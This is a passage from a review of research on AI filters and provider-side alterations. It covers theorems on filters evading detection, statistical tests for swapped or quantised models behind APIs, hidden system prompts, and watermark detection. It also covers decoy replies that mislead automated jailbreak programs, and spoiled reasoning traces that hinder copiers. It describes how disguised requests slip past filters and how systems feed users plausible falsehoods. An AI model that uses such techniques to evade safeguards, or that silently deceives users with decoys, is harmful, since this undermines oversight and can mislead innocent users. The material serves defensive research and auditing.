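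Switching between filters helps less when they are accurate, because accurate filters seldom disagree. If each is wrong on 2% of requests, they can disagree on at most 4%, and the error of the prober's copy is at most 2%. In tests on the Enron email collection, Vorobeychik and Li found that switching hampered copying when the filters had little training data, but the benefit faded as the filters improved. In their basic model, which weighs the prober's errors against the filter's own, the best policy is usually either to switch with equal probability or to use only the better filter.

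### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Everything so far concerns attackers who learn from a filter's responses. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filtering that involves no probing. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

The main theorem concerns filters that read requests before the model does. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve, however many machines are used. The formal proof relies on a particular puzzle from 1996, which cryptographers believe is secure but have not proved secure. The theorem also assumes that innocent requests vary a great deal, that the filter must let nearly all of them through, and that the filter runs much faster than the model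 and cannot inspect its internal workings.

Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues show that any model has a modified version that behaves like the original on almost all innocent requests, but for which someone can efficiently write disguised requests that make it respond as the original would to openly harmful ones. For this version, no sufficiently fast filter can tell the disguised requests from innocent ones much better than by guessing. A test with unlimited time could separate the two kinds almost perfectly (their total variation distance is close to 1), but the filter lacks the time to run it.

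"Much faster" here means that if the model needs about t steps for each word or word fragment, the filter's running time grows more slowly than t raised to some power below one. If that power were one half and the model took a million steps, the filter would have to take fewer than about a thousand for the theorem to apply. A filter that uses a tenth as much computation as the model might fall outside the theorem. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

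The theorem also shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that an outside body cannot inspect a closed model, so its filter would have to work for every possible model, and that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. That is a good argument against promising that a lightweight filter will catch everything, but it does not show how often today's filters fail. *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, a Berkeley dissertation, provides some evidence on that question. It found that attacks exploiting the gap in computing power succeeded against major chat services.

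For filters that check finished answers, Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies only when neither the filter nor the model can assess the harm in an answer, for example when a complex business plan causes harm only once someone acts on it. The limit does not apply to a filter that looks for a known name or a copyrighted passage.

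Another of their theorems covers filters that rewrite requests instead of blocking them. It assumes that the text contains a hidden mark that survives every edit the filter is allowed to make. The formal version also assumes that the attacker and the model share a secret key. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that is free to rewrite the request so thoroughly that the mark disappears.

Hiding, delaying or randomising the signal that a filter has fired does not lift the limit on request filters, because the attacker in the proof never uses the filter's responses. The same disguised requests pass every filter fast enough to fall under the theorem, including filters the attacker has never seen. Secrecy can still slow people who work by trial and error, and the query counts above apply to them. To escape the theorem, a provider has to give the filter computing power closer to the model's or access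 to the model's internal workings, which is easier for a company filtering its own model than for an outside body.

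## Experiments on detecting a swapped or modified model

Users seldom have trusted, unaltered answers to compare with the ones they receive. Researchers can get them when a company rents out an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that define a trained model). They run their own copy and compare its answers with the company's. Several groups have used this method to test whether a service runs the model it advertises. These experiments don't test whether a filter altered a particular answer, but they provide measured detection rates, whereas the theory relied on assumed pass rates.

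### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detection as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

Looking for identical answers fails on small samples, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. Gao and colleagues instead used a type of string kernel, a similarity measure that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or fragment of a word). If two answers from the trusted copy agree at A positions on average, two from the service at B, and one from each at C, the test statistic is A + B − 2C. With averages of 12, 14 and 10, for example, it is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If the service runs the same model, the three averages differ only by chance and the statistic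 is close to 0. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If the real statistic exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the service differs, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

In the main experiment, five open models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with about ten answers per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. Gao and colleagues altered the models either by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in the text, or by quantisation, which saves money by storing the weights less precisely. The test's median power, its chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. Power was much lower for the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

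Replacing the model altogether was easier to detect. The test caught every swap between different models except those within the Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test passages came from Wikipedia. A restriction trained into a model might therefore leave traces in answers on unrelated subjects, whereas a separate filter would not because it doesn't change the model.

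In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, which offered four Llama models between them. An endpoint is one model as offered by one company. Since many companies use 16-bit weights, an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven of the 31 failed, and each test cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and one of its Llama models was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together.ai's endpoints all passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantisation.

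An endpoint that failed the test did not always give worse answers. On programming tasks, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps.

### Mild compression and partial substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for changes that such tests miss. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 examples of each. Accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time. Benchmark scores also barely changed, with the larger Llama 3 model solving 88.4% of school mathematics problems at full precision and 87.5% in 8-bit form. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family, and a hidden instruction could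 usually make it claim another identity.

Model equality testing also performed poorly. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed version, lower than Gao and colleagues had reported for 8-bit compression. It did better on larger models, but not when the provider mixed answers from both versions. When 20% of answers came from the compressed model, the test flagged a difference about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate.

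*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester's own copy of the model generates 100 answers to the same prompt, and the test ranks the service's answer among them by how unlikely the copy would be to produce its words. If the models match, every rank is equally likely. The researchers varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model, from none to all, and averaged the test's detection rate across those shares. The average was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit versions, depending on the model, and between 5% and 13% for 8-bit versions, little better than the false-alarm rate.

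Failing to notice a compressed model does most users little harm if it scores within a point of the original. A swap to a much weaker model matters more, but ordinary questions may not reveal it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models. At one, the supposed GPT-4o-mini behaved like the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. In direct tests, the two models scored similarly on a set of science questions (44.6% and 42.9%), but on a mathematics competition GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and Qwen 3.3%.

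Of the 24 reseller endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which matches answers to a library of known models. To check their methods, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built services whose true models they knew. On these services, the fingerprint test missed 5% of substitutions and model equality testing missed 18.7%.

### Separating substitutes from ordinary variation

Honest companies can serve the same model with different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are), different penalties for repetition, and different added instructions. A test that compares a service with one fixed reference can therefore wrongly indicate that the model was swapped.

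Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to allow for this variation. Their test gives each answer a score for how unlikely it is under the tester's copy of the advertised model, in standard deviations from what that model would typically write. It then picks the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance out, which corrects for most changes that affect every answer. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3. For one model's longer answers, the test raised an alarm if there were more than five of these out of 200, a limit based on running the model in 19 legitimate configurations.

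On 26 ordinary commercial endpoints, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In most cases, it also detected substitution when only 10% of answers were replaced. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the earlier tests by Gao's and Zhu's groups to tolerate the same honest variation, those tests detected none of the 10% substitutions on which they were tried. The table shows API-TAIL's power with 200 requests when different models replaced Qwen3.8-27B and wrote answers of ordinary length.

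| Substitute | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling with a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

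A swap to the previous release was the hardest to detect. This suggests that fallbacks will also be hard to detect, since they often go to an older model from the same developer, as when OpenAI sent GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2.

Other recent tests use questions chosen to reveal differences between models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller meaningful money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

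Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked models for short random strings, such as coin flips or digits, because each model's choices are biased in a distinctive way. When a substitute model wrote 30% of the answers, they detected it 85% of the time on average, after excluding pairs of models whose strings were too similar. If they had already sampled the substitute, they could also estimate its share of the answers to within four percentage points. But the method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies offering the same model, because of differences in numerical precision and software, so it can detect changes that most users would not care about.

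### Token probabilities and trusted hardware

Testers can also use token probabilities, where a service provides them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token and averaged the logarithm of its probability. This detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Chauvin and colleagues later matched the best probability-based methods using text alone. They used prompts for which the model was equally likely to begin its answer with two or more different words, and they found such prompts easily for most of the endpoints they tried.

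Tests that use token probabilities also have practical limits. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities shifted slightly with the hardware and software, so a tester has to know how much variation is normal. Of the 11 providers they listed in March 2025, four, including Anthropic, gave customers no token probabilities. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

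Cai and colleagues considered trusted hardware the strongest protection. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot tamper with, and can produce a signed statement of which program and model are running inside it. The customer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the AI company. In their test on an Nvidia H100 chip, using this protection reduced total output by less than 3% under heavy load and by about 15% for a single request. However, the provider has to agree to use it, and the statement would rule out hidden changes only if it covered everything that handles the request or the answer, including any separate filter.

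### Hidden instructions

Many services add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. This prompt can change answers without changing the model. Zhu and colleagues secretly added prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, and their test detected these prompts with an average power of 86% to 90%.

To help companies recognise copies of their own system prompts, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, collected 288,000 answers from four model families. The choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variation. Given a copy and an unrelated service running the same model, their method ranked the copy as the closer match to the original 87.6% of the time. But the method was easy to disrupt. On one task with short answers, adding a single sentence asking for a formal tone reduced its accuracy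 from 97.8% to 54.7%, close to guessing.

*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method for testing whether a service uses a particular prompt. The tester puts the same questions to the service and to a model given the suspected prompt, then converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If the averages of the two sets differ by more than they typically would after randomly shuffling answers between the sets, the prompts probably differ. The tester needs a good guess at the prompt's wording, which users facing an undisclosed filter seldom have.

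Harmless system prompts can also cause false alarms in these tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, gave five unchanged models a system prompt that was a single space, a line telling the model to be helpful, or a customer-service script. Model equality testing wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and Zhu's test did so in 8. Formatting can mislead too: Zhu and colleagues found that a missing leading space in one provider's answers was enough to make model equality testing flag the service every time. After they restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

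To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues compared which tool a model chose when several could do the job, such as three calendar programs. This test raised only one false alarm in the same 15 cases. It detected all 630 full swaps between different models but missed a substitute that answered half of the requests.

A filter might be a hidden instruction, in which case the tool test's insensitivity to such instructions is a drawback for someone looking for the filter. The text-based tests would detect the instruction, but could not distinguish an instruction to be polite from one to answer certain questions badly.

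Billing data can help users detect a modified model, because providers report how many tokens each request contained and customers can count the tokens they sent. Wang and colleagues compared these counts for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that 44% departed from the model's official format. At least some were adding hidden instructions. A filter that adds a warning to a request could be detected the same way if the provider includes the added text in its count.

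Providers can also steer a model by adjusting its internal signals as it generates text. A two-sample test should detect steering strong enough to change many answers, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested steering.

### Watermarks as small deliberate changes

A watermark slightly changes how a model chooses its words so that the provider can later recognise the text. Users are not supposed to notice this change, so attempts to detect watermarks are a good test of how well a provider can hide a small change.

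*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for three families of watermark. Red-green watermarks favour certain words depending on the few tokens just before them. To test for these, Gloaguen and colleagues asked a model to finish a sentence with one of four fruits, and varied both the start of the sentence and a run of digits just before the missing word. The digits should have little effect on the choice of fruit in an unmarked model, but in a marked one, a given run of digits pushes the model towards or away from the same fruit however the sentence begins.

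Another family keeps the words as likely as before but uses a secret key to decide the random choices. Averaged over all positions in the key, a single answer has the normal distribution, so the total variation distance is zero and nobody can detect the watermark from one answer. Repetition exposes it, because the key allows only a limited number of different answers to each prompt. If that number is K, then n requests produce on average

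K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

different answers. With K = 256, a thousand requests produce about 251, whereas an unmarked model could write almost a thousand.

Gloaguen and colleagues found all three families of watermark easy to detect on open models. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) also identified almost all mainstream watermarking methods, and concluded that a provider could hide a watermark better by choosing among several keys at random. A small change is therefore easier to find when it follows a fixed pattern and the tester knows what kind of pattern to look for.

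A commercial model was harder to test. Anthropic announced that its models released after 2 August 2026 would carry a version of the SynthID-Text watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran the fruit test on Claude Fable in ten configurations and never detected the watermark. Using an open model, he showed how the test could miss one. SynthID-Text turns off when a sequence of tokens repeats. If the system counts the user's prompt as part of the text so far, asking the model to copy digits from the prompt turns the watermark off in the part of the answer used for the test.

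Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to put together a long number itself. The number's last digit shifted Fable's choice of fruit by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 points for two related Claude models then thought to be unmarked. But an unmarked open model shifted by 59 points, so the result did not prove that Fable was watermarked. The evidence became stronger when Anthropic later listed the two related models as watermarked and one of them developed a shift of the same size and pattern as Fable's. A test that works on a researcher's own models can evidently miss a change the provider has publicly announced.

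### Whole services and rare firings

A subject filter alters a much smaller share of answers than were swapped in these experiments. At the 0.03% rate Anthropic expected for its planned silent limits, there is a 94% chance that none of 200 randomly chosen requests would get an altered answer. Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that the number of requests needed to detect a substitute is roughly inversely proportional to the share of swapped answers, if some answers clearly come from the substitute. Detecting a 0.03% share would then take about a thousand times as many requests as detecting a 30% share. If the original model sometimes gives similar answers, it could take nearly a million times as many.

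The requests would also have to resemble those that trigger the filter, which coin flips, calendar tools and Wikipedia passages seldom do. The choice of questions matters even for changes that affect a whole service. In Gao and colleagues' audit, one Llama endpoint from the company Fireworks passed the test on Wikipedia passages but failed it on programming tasks and everyday instructions.

In Zhu and colleagues' definition of the problem, a dishonest provider's chance of substitution can depend on the prompt, as it does in a filter with a fallback. But their experiments, like those of Cai's and Mei's groups, swapped a random fraction of answers regardless of the prompt. The resulting estimates of statistical power apply to a filter only if the tester can choose requests that trigger it often.

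A filter on a closed model also leaves the tester without a trusted copy. Someone checking a reseller can use the developer's official API as the reference, but that API is itself suspect if the developer may be altering answers. The tester can still compare the API's current answers with older, unaltered ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest, or with those of a likely substitute.

### Matched requests on either side of a boundary

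Because the filter rarely fires, a tester could write pairs of requests that differ only in whether they fall under the suspected rule. One request might ask the model to fix an error in a payroll program, and the other to fix the same error in a network scanner. If the service solved 90% of the payroll tasks and 70% of the scanner tasks, the difference could come from a filter, or the model might be worse at fixing network scanners.

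Running the same pairs on a similar model without the filter helps separate these explanations. If that model solves 90% of both kinds, difficulty does not account for the 20-point gap. Detecting the gap with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss would take about 100 answers of each kind from each model, or 400 in all. If the comparison model solves only 75% of the scanner tasks, five points remain unexplained, and detecting that difference with the same risks would take about 2,000 answers of each kind from each model. The comparison assumes that both models find network scanners equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee when they come from different developers or generations.

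A user could also test for a filter by sending a series of requests that moves in small steps from ordinary programming towards offensive security. The difficulty should change gradually, so a sudden drop in answer quality would suggest a filter with a fixed threshold. The drop would be less sharp if the filter made many errors near its threshold.

None of the studies above compared matched requests across a filter's boundary. Desyatirikov's watermark test came closest, by accident, because it sent Claude Fable nearly identical requests, each containing a 40-digit number whose first 39 digits never changed. Fable refused 44% of the requests, while the two related models refused none. In the first round, the number of refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

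No sensible rule would restrict one final digit more than another. A tester who compared only two of these requests could easily have mistaken a quirk for a policy, so a matched experiment needs many pairs, including harmless ones that show how much refusals vary for no good reason. The refusals also spoiled the watermark test, because under Desyatirikov's plan he could not draw a firm conclusion if they clustered by digit. He could see and count the refusals, but if Fable had silently altered its answers instead, the altered answers would have stayed in the data and might have looked like the effect of a watermark.

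## Experiments with decoy answers and deliberately spoiled outputs

Some defences work only if the recipient does not notice them. A provider can send a suspected attacker a decoy, so that the attacker stops before getting anything harmful. It can also spoil its answers slightly, so that a rival's model trained on them performs worse. Researchers have tested both defences, but have mostly measured how much they hinder the attacker or rival, and seldom whether anyone could spot the alteration.

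### Decoys against automated attacks

A jailbreak is a request worded to get round a model's safety rules. Attackers can automate the search for one with a program in which one language model writes a request and a second judges the reply. The program rewords the request until the second model reports success. An open refusal helps the program because it shows that the search has to continue. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents ProAct, a defence that sends a decoy answer instead. If the second model scores the decoy as a success, the program stops.

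ProAct uses three language models, or one model in three roles. The first checks whether the user wants something harmful, based on the conversation. If so, it passes a short description of the topic, such as "hacking", to the second, which writes the decoy. The second model never sees the original request, so it is less likely to answer the request by accident. The third imitates an attacker's judge and sends the decoy back for revision until it looks convincing or the attempts run out. Many decoys present a string, such as emoji or hexadecimal digits, as encoded instructions with full details, although the string contains nothing useful.

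Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models, including Llama-3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4.1-mini. They used four attack programs and four collections of harmful requests (HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench). On average, the share of attacks that succeeded fell by 28 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model, and the largest single drop was from 94% to 2%. ProAct did less well against X-Teaming, a program that attacks over several turns of conversation. On AIR-Bench, X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 97% to 80%.

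Some of this improvement could have come from recognising attacks rather than from the decoys. A further test on 3,817 AIR-Bench requests separates the two effects. X-Teaming succeeded 88.7% of the time against an undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 86.6% when ProAct's first model worked alone, without decoys, and 29.7% against the full system. Decoys therefore stopped X-Teaming far more often than recognising its requests did.

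However, the decoys faced a judge that was easy to fool. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the attacks, judged the replies and filled all three roles in ProAct, so the decoys had already passed a check by the same model that judged them for the attacker. Zhao and colleagues also had the stronger GPT-5 rate how fully 100 decoys complied with the harmful requests. It gave them an average of 4.52 out of 5, compared with 4.80 from GPT-4.1-mini, so the decoys were not exploiting a weakness peculiar to one model. But the attack programs ran with their original settings, which did not account for decoys, and nobody tried to use what the decoys claimed to provide.

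### HoneyTrap

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant partly to waste an attacker's time. It divides the work among four agents, each a language model with an assigned role. The Threat Interceptor pauses and gives vague replies. The Misdirection Controller writes long, technical-sounding answers that suggest the attacker is close to success. The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and identifies the attacker's tactics. The System Harmonizer reviews the other agents' replies and adjusts the strategy. The replies become more deceptive as the conversation looks more suspicious.

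To test HoneyTrap, Li and colleagues wrote 100 conversations of three to ten turns in which harmless questions gradually lead to a forbidden request. They compared it with four defences that add safety instructions to the prompt. For each measure, the table gives HoneyTrap's result and the best result among the other four.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, best alternative | Attacks succeeding, HoneyTrap | Conversations counted as misleading, best alternative | Conversations counted as misleading, HoneyTrap |
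|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.4% | 6.4% | 24.3% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 27.6% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 14.0% | 28.6% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 32.0% | 67% |

The figures for misleading conversations are weak evidence of deception. A conversation counts as misleading if automated judges give at least one reply a score of exactly 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Self-Reminder, one of the alternatives, only reminds the model to behave responsibly and does not try to deceive anyone, yet 21% to 32% of its conversations counted as misleading. The measure evidently counts vague answers of any kind. Human raters broadly agreed with the automated judges, but they were rating harmfulness, and none of them was an attacker who could have been deceived by the reply.

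The agents add 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to each exchange, which Li and colleagues count as a benefit because it slows the attacker, though a person would hardly notice the delay. Li and colleagues also found that, after 20 turns with GPT-4, conversations had used 57.1% more tokens with HoneyTrap than with the defences they compared it with. Elsewhere they report that attackers used 19.8 times as many resources, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Because the token count covers a fixed number of turns, it can show that the exchanges became longer, but not that a real attacker would have stayed for all 20.

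Li and colleagues also report a test against "adaptive" attackers, who succeeded between 2% and 17% of the time. Here "adaptive" means that the attacker puts everything into one elaborate request instead of a long conversation, not that the attacker knows about the decoys and responds to them.

### Attackers who can check

An automated judge reads a reply and scores it, whereas someone who wants working malware will run the code, and someone who receives coded instructions will decode them. Decoding would expose most of ProAct's coded decoys within minutes. Attackers, like other users, can eventually detect failures on tasks they can check, so fooling a judge is weak evidence that a decoy would fool them. An attacker who detects a decoy loses one run of the attack program and learns that the provider uses decoys. The next version could then check each apparent success before stopping.

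A decoy should go undetected for longer when checking is slow or expensive, as with a procedure that can only be tested in a laboratory. Decoys might also work better if attackers know they exist. Suppose that, out of 100 attempts, 30 produce a real harmful answer and 60 produce a convincing decoy. If an attacker cannot tell them apart, each apparent success has only a one-in-three chance of being real, and the attacker may decide not to risk weeks of work on it. This deterrence could be the main benefit of decoys once their use became public, but neither Zhao's group nor Li's tested it.

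### Innocent users who receive a decoy

A user whose legitimate request is refused knows to look elsewhere, but one who receives a decoy may act on a plausible falsehood. For example, a network administrator might ask for code to test whether a server has a known flaw. If the filter misclassifies the request as an attack and supplies code that does nothing, the test will find no problem, and the administrator may leave the flaw unrepaired.

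One of Li and colleagues' attack conversations shows how easily this could happen. The user first asks whether politicians should be accountable, and the system estimates a 9% probability of malice. A question about investigating substance abuse among leaders raises the estimate to 34%. A third, about past leaders whose impairments affected major decisions, raises it to 55% and triggers a significant defensive response. The scripted attacker is working towards a defamatory article, but a history student could ask the same three questions.

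Both groups reply that ordinary users are safe. ProAct's first model is meant to keep innocent people out of the decoy system, and it decides by a vote that one side must win by at least two votes. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions about things like length and format, ProAct changed two models' scores by at most two percentage points. In a separate check on 100 harmless IFEval tasks, it added an average of 3.4 tokens of output, compared with about 814 on harmful requests. A single decoy of typical length would have raised the average by about eight tokens, so probably none of the 100 tasks received one.

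Finding zero decoys in 100 tasks is reassuring about everyday requests, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and even a much lower rate would matter in a large service. If 30 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would send decoys to about 100 innocent users and at most 30 attackers. IFEval's tasks also don't involve security, drugs or weapons, the subjects where a filter is most likely to wrongly flag a harmless request.

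A February 2026 version of the ProAct paper offers another safeguard, which is to send a decoy only when the protected model has refused the request. An innocent user who receives a decoy would therefore have been refused anyway. But models sometimes refuse innocent requests, and with this safeguard those users get a false answer instead of a refusal.

The evidence for HoneyTrap is weaker. Li and colleagues tested it on 100 harmless conversations about subjects such as writing, mathematics and programming, and the four models had average helpfulness scores between 7.06 and 8.39. They conclude that the defence does not harm normal use, but they give no scores for the same models without it. These conversations, too, came from general-purpose collections of safe tasks rather than from the borderline subjects that matter most.

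### Spoiling answers for copiers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. This is a common and legitimate technique, but a rival can also use it to copy a commercial model cheaply. The idea of poisoning a model's answers to prevent such copying predates chatbots. *Prediction Poisoning* (2020), by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, applies it to classifiers that return a probability for each label, such as 80% for "cat" and 15% for "fox". The defence shifts these probabilities so that training on them pushes the copy in the wrong direction. It limits the size of the shift, and one variant never changes the most likely label, so a customer who needs only that label is unaffected.

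Language models give copiers richer material. Many write out their reasoning before the final answer, and this text, called a reasoning trace, is especially useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, spoil the trace by changing how the teacher chooses each token. The teacher normally chooses token x with a probability proportional to p(x)^(1/τ), where p(x) is the model's own probability for x and τ is the temperature. Under antidistillation sampling, the probability is proportional to

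p(x)^(1/τ) × exp(λ × Δ(x)),

where Δ(x) estimates how much worse a student would do on a chosen test after training on x, and λ sets the strength of the defence. If two tokens are equally likely and λ × Δ(x) is 0 for one and 0.7 for the other, the more harmful token becomes about twice as likely as the other, because e^0.7 is about 2.

The provider does not know which student the copier will train, so it estimates Δ(x) with a small stand-in model. It makes a second version of the stand-in, with weights shifted slightly in the direction that most worsens its test results. Δ(x) is positive for a token when the worsened version gives it a higher probability than the original does. The provider can prepare both versions in advance, but then has to run each once per token.

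Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the student, and tested them on mathematics problems. For comparison, they also spoiled the traces by raising the temperature. The teacher's accuracy then had to fall to 20% before the student did worse than if it had never seen the traces, whereas with antidistillation sampling the teacher could still score 70%. The defence worked even though the student and the stand-in came from different model families.

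In the published examples, a trace about saving for a wallet was readable apart from a few slips and stray words when the teacher's accuracy was 82%. At 70.8%, a trace about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" repeated and a refusal to help with sales calculations, but ended with a correct solution. A trace produced by raising the temperature, at nearly the same accuracy, was fluent English. A customer who checked only the final answers could not have told the two methods apart, but anyone who read the traces would have noticed the difference at once. Savani and colleagues did not measure how often people or programs could spot the altered traces.

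### What accuracy leaves out

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem, including traces that switch to another language after an English question. It argues that the teacher's accuracy alone understates the harm to users, because the final answer can stay correct while the reasoning becomes unusable. This matters to students who want to learn a method and to professionals who have to check one.

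Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, treated detectability as part of the problem. They found that an average trace from antidistillation sampling had about 600 repeated tokens and that about 59% of it had no meaningful content, so a program that needs little compute could detect it. After the teacher has finished, their alternative, TARS, deletes the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, starting with those that express doubt, make plans or check earlier steps, and leaves the final answer unchanged. A language model rated the shortened traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency and completeness.

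| Defence | Teacher's accuracy on MATH | Trace quality on MATH | Teacher's accuracy on GSM8K | Trace quality on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 4.62 | 88.9% | 4.89 |
| Antidistillation sampling, weakest setting tested | 53.8% | 4.44 | 38.6% | 3.04 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest setting tested | 40.2% | 2.97 | 11.4% | 1.35 |
| TARS, up to 5 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 4.34 | 88.9% | 4.68 |
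| TARS, up to 30 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 2.56 | 88.9% | 1.06 |

TARS does not lower the accuracy of the answers users receive, but in its strongest form it leaves almost no explanation worth reading on GSM8K. The student's accuracy fell further as TARS deleted more sentences, so a provider that wants to hinder the copier more must still give its customers worse explanations.

Whether TARS or antidistillation sampling is harder to detect depends on the test. Hartman and colleagues compared altered traces with clean ones by vocabulary and by meaning. With five sentences deleted, TARS stayed closer to the clean traces than antidistillation sampling did at any setting. On GSM8K, the order reversed once TARS deleted 20 or more sentences. They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a separate language model predicts a text. For TARS, it rose to between 1.6 and 6.8 times the normal level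 on GSM8K, while for antidistillation sampling it stayed slightly below normal. A copier who relied on perplexity would therefore find TARS easier to spot. Hartman and colleagues give more weight to vocabulary and meaning because they consider these closer to human perception. However, they report distances and a language model's ratings, and no human readers tried to pick out the altered traces. Customers would also lack the clean traces needed to compare vocabulary and meaning.

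Hartman and colleagues tested copiers who expected a defence and took simple countermeasures. These countermeasures improved the student model's results under antidistillation sampling but largely failed against TARS.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used an assistant model to rewrite the whole trace. They refined the model's instructions by measuring which wording most harmed stand-in student models. The students' accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, with larger drops for stronger students, while the teacher's accuracy held steady or improved. The rewritten traces had to keep their meaning, to make the changes hard for a copier to spot and remove, but such traces can still have a recognisable style.

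Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, made milder changes, removing the model's remarks to itself and putting conclusions before the reasoning that supports them. They report that this hampered student models with up to 32 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues agree that the method preserves meaning better than earlier ones, but think it has a limited effect on copying.

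### Copiers who keep training

Spoiled traces can harm a student model because it learns from whatever text it is trained on. The company doing the copying is harder to fool, because it will test the finished student and can see poor scores. It may then filter the data, collect more or train further. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that no one can say definitely whether such a defence works without specifying what the attacker can do. Using antidistillation sampling as an example, they show that different assumptions about the attacker can change the verdict.

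Further training makes a particularly large difference. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small students on traces from antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. They then trained the students with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. Students trained on traces from the two weaker settings almost caught up with one trained on clean traces. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning but no traces, so the spoiled traces had still helped them.

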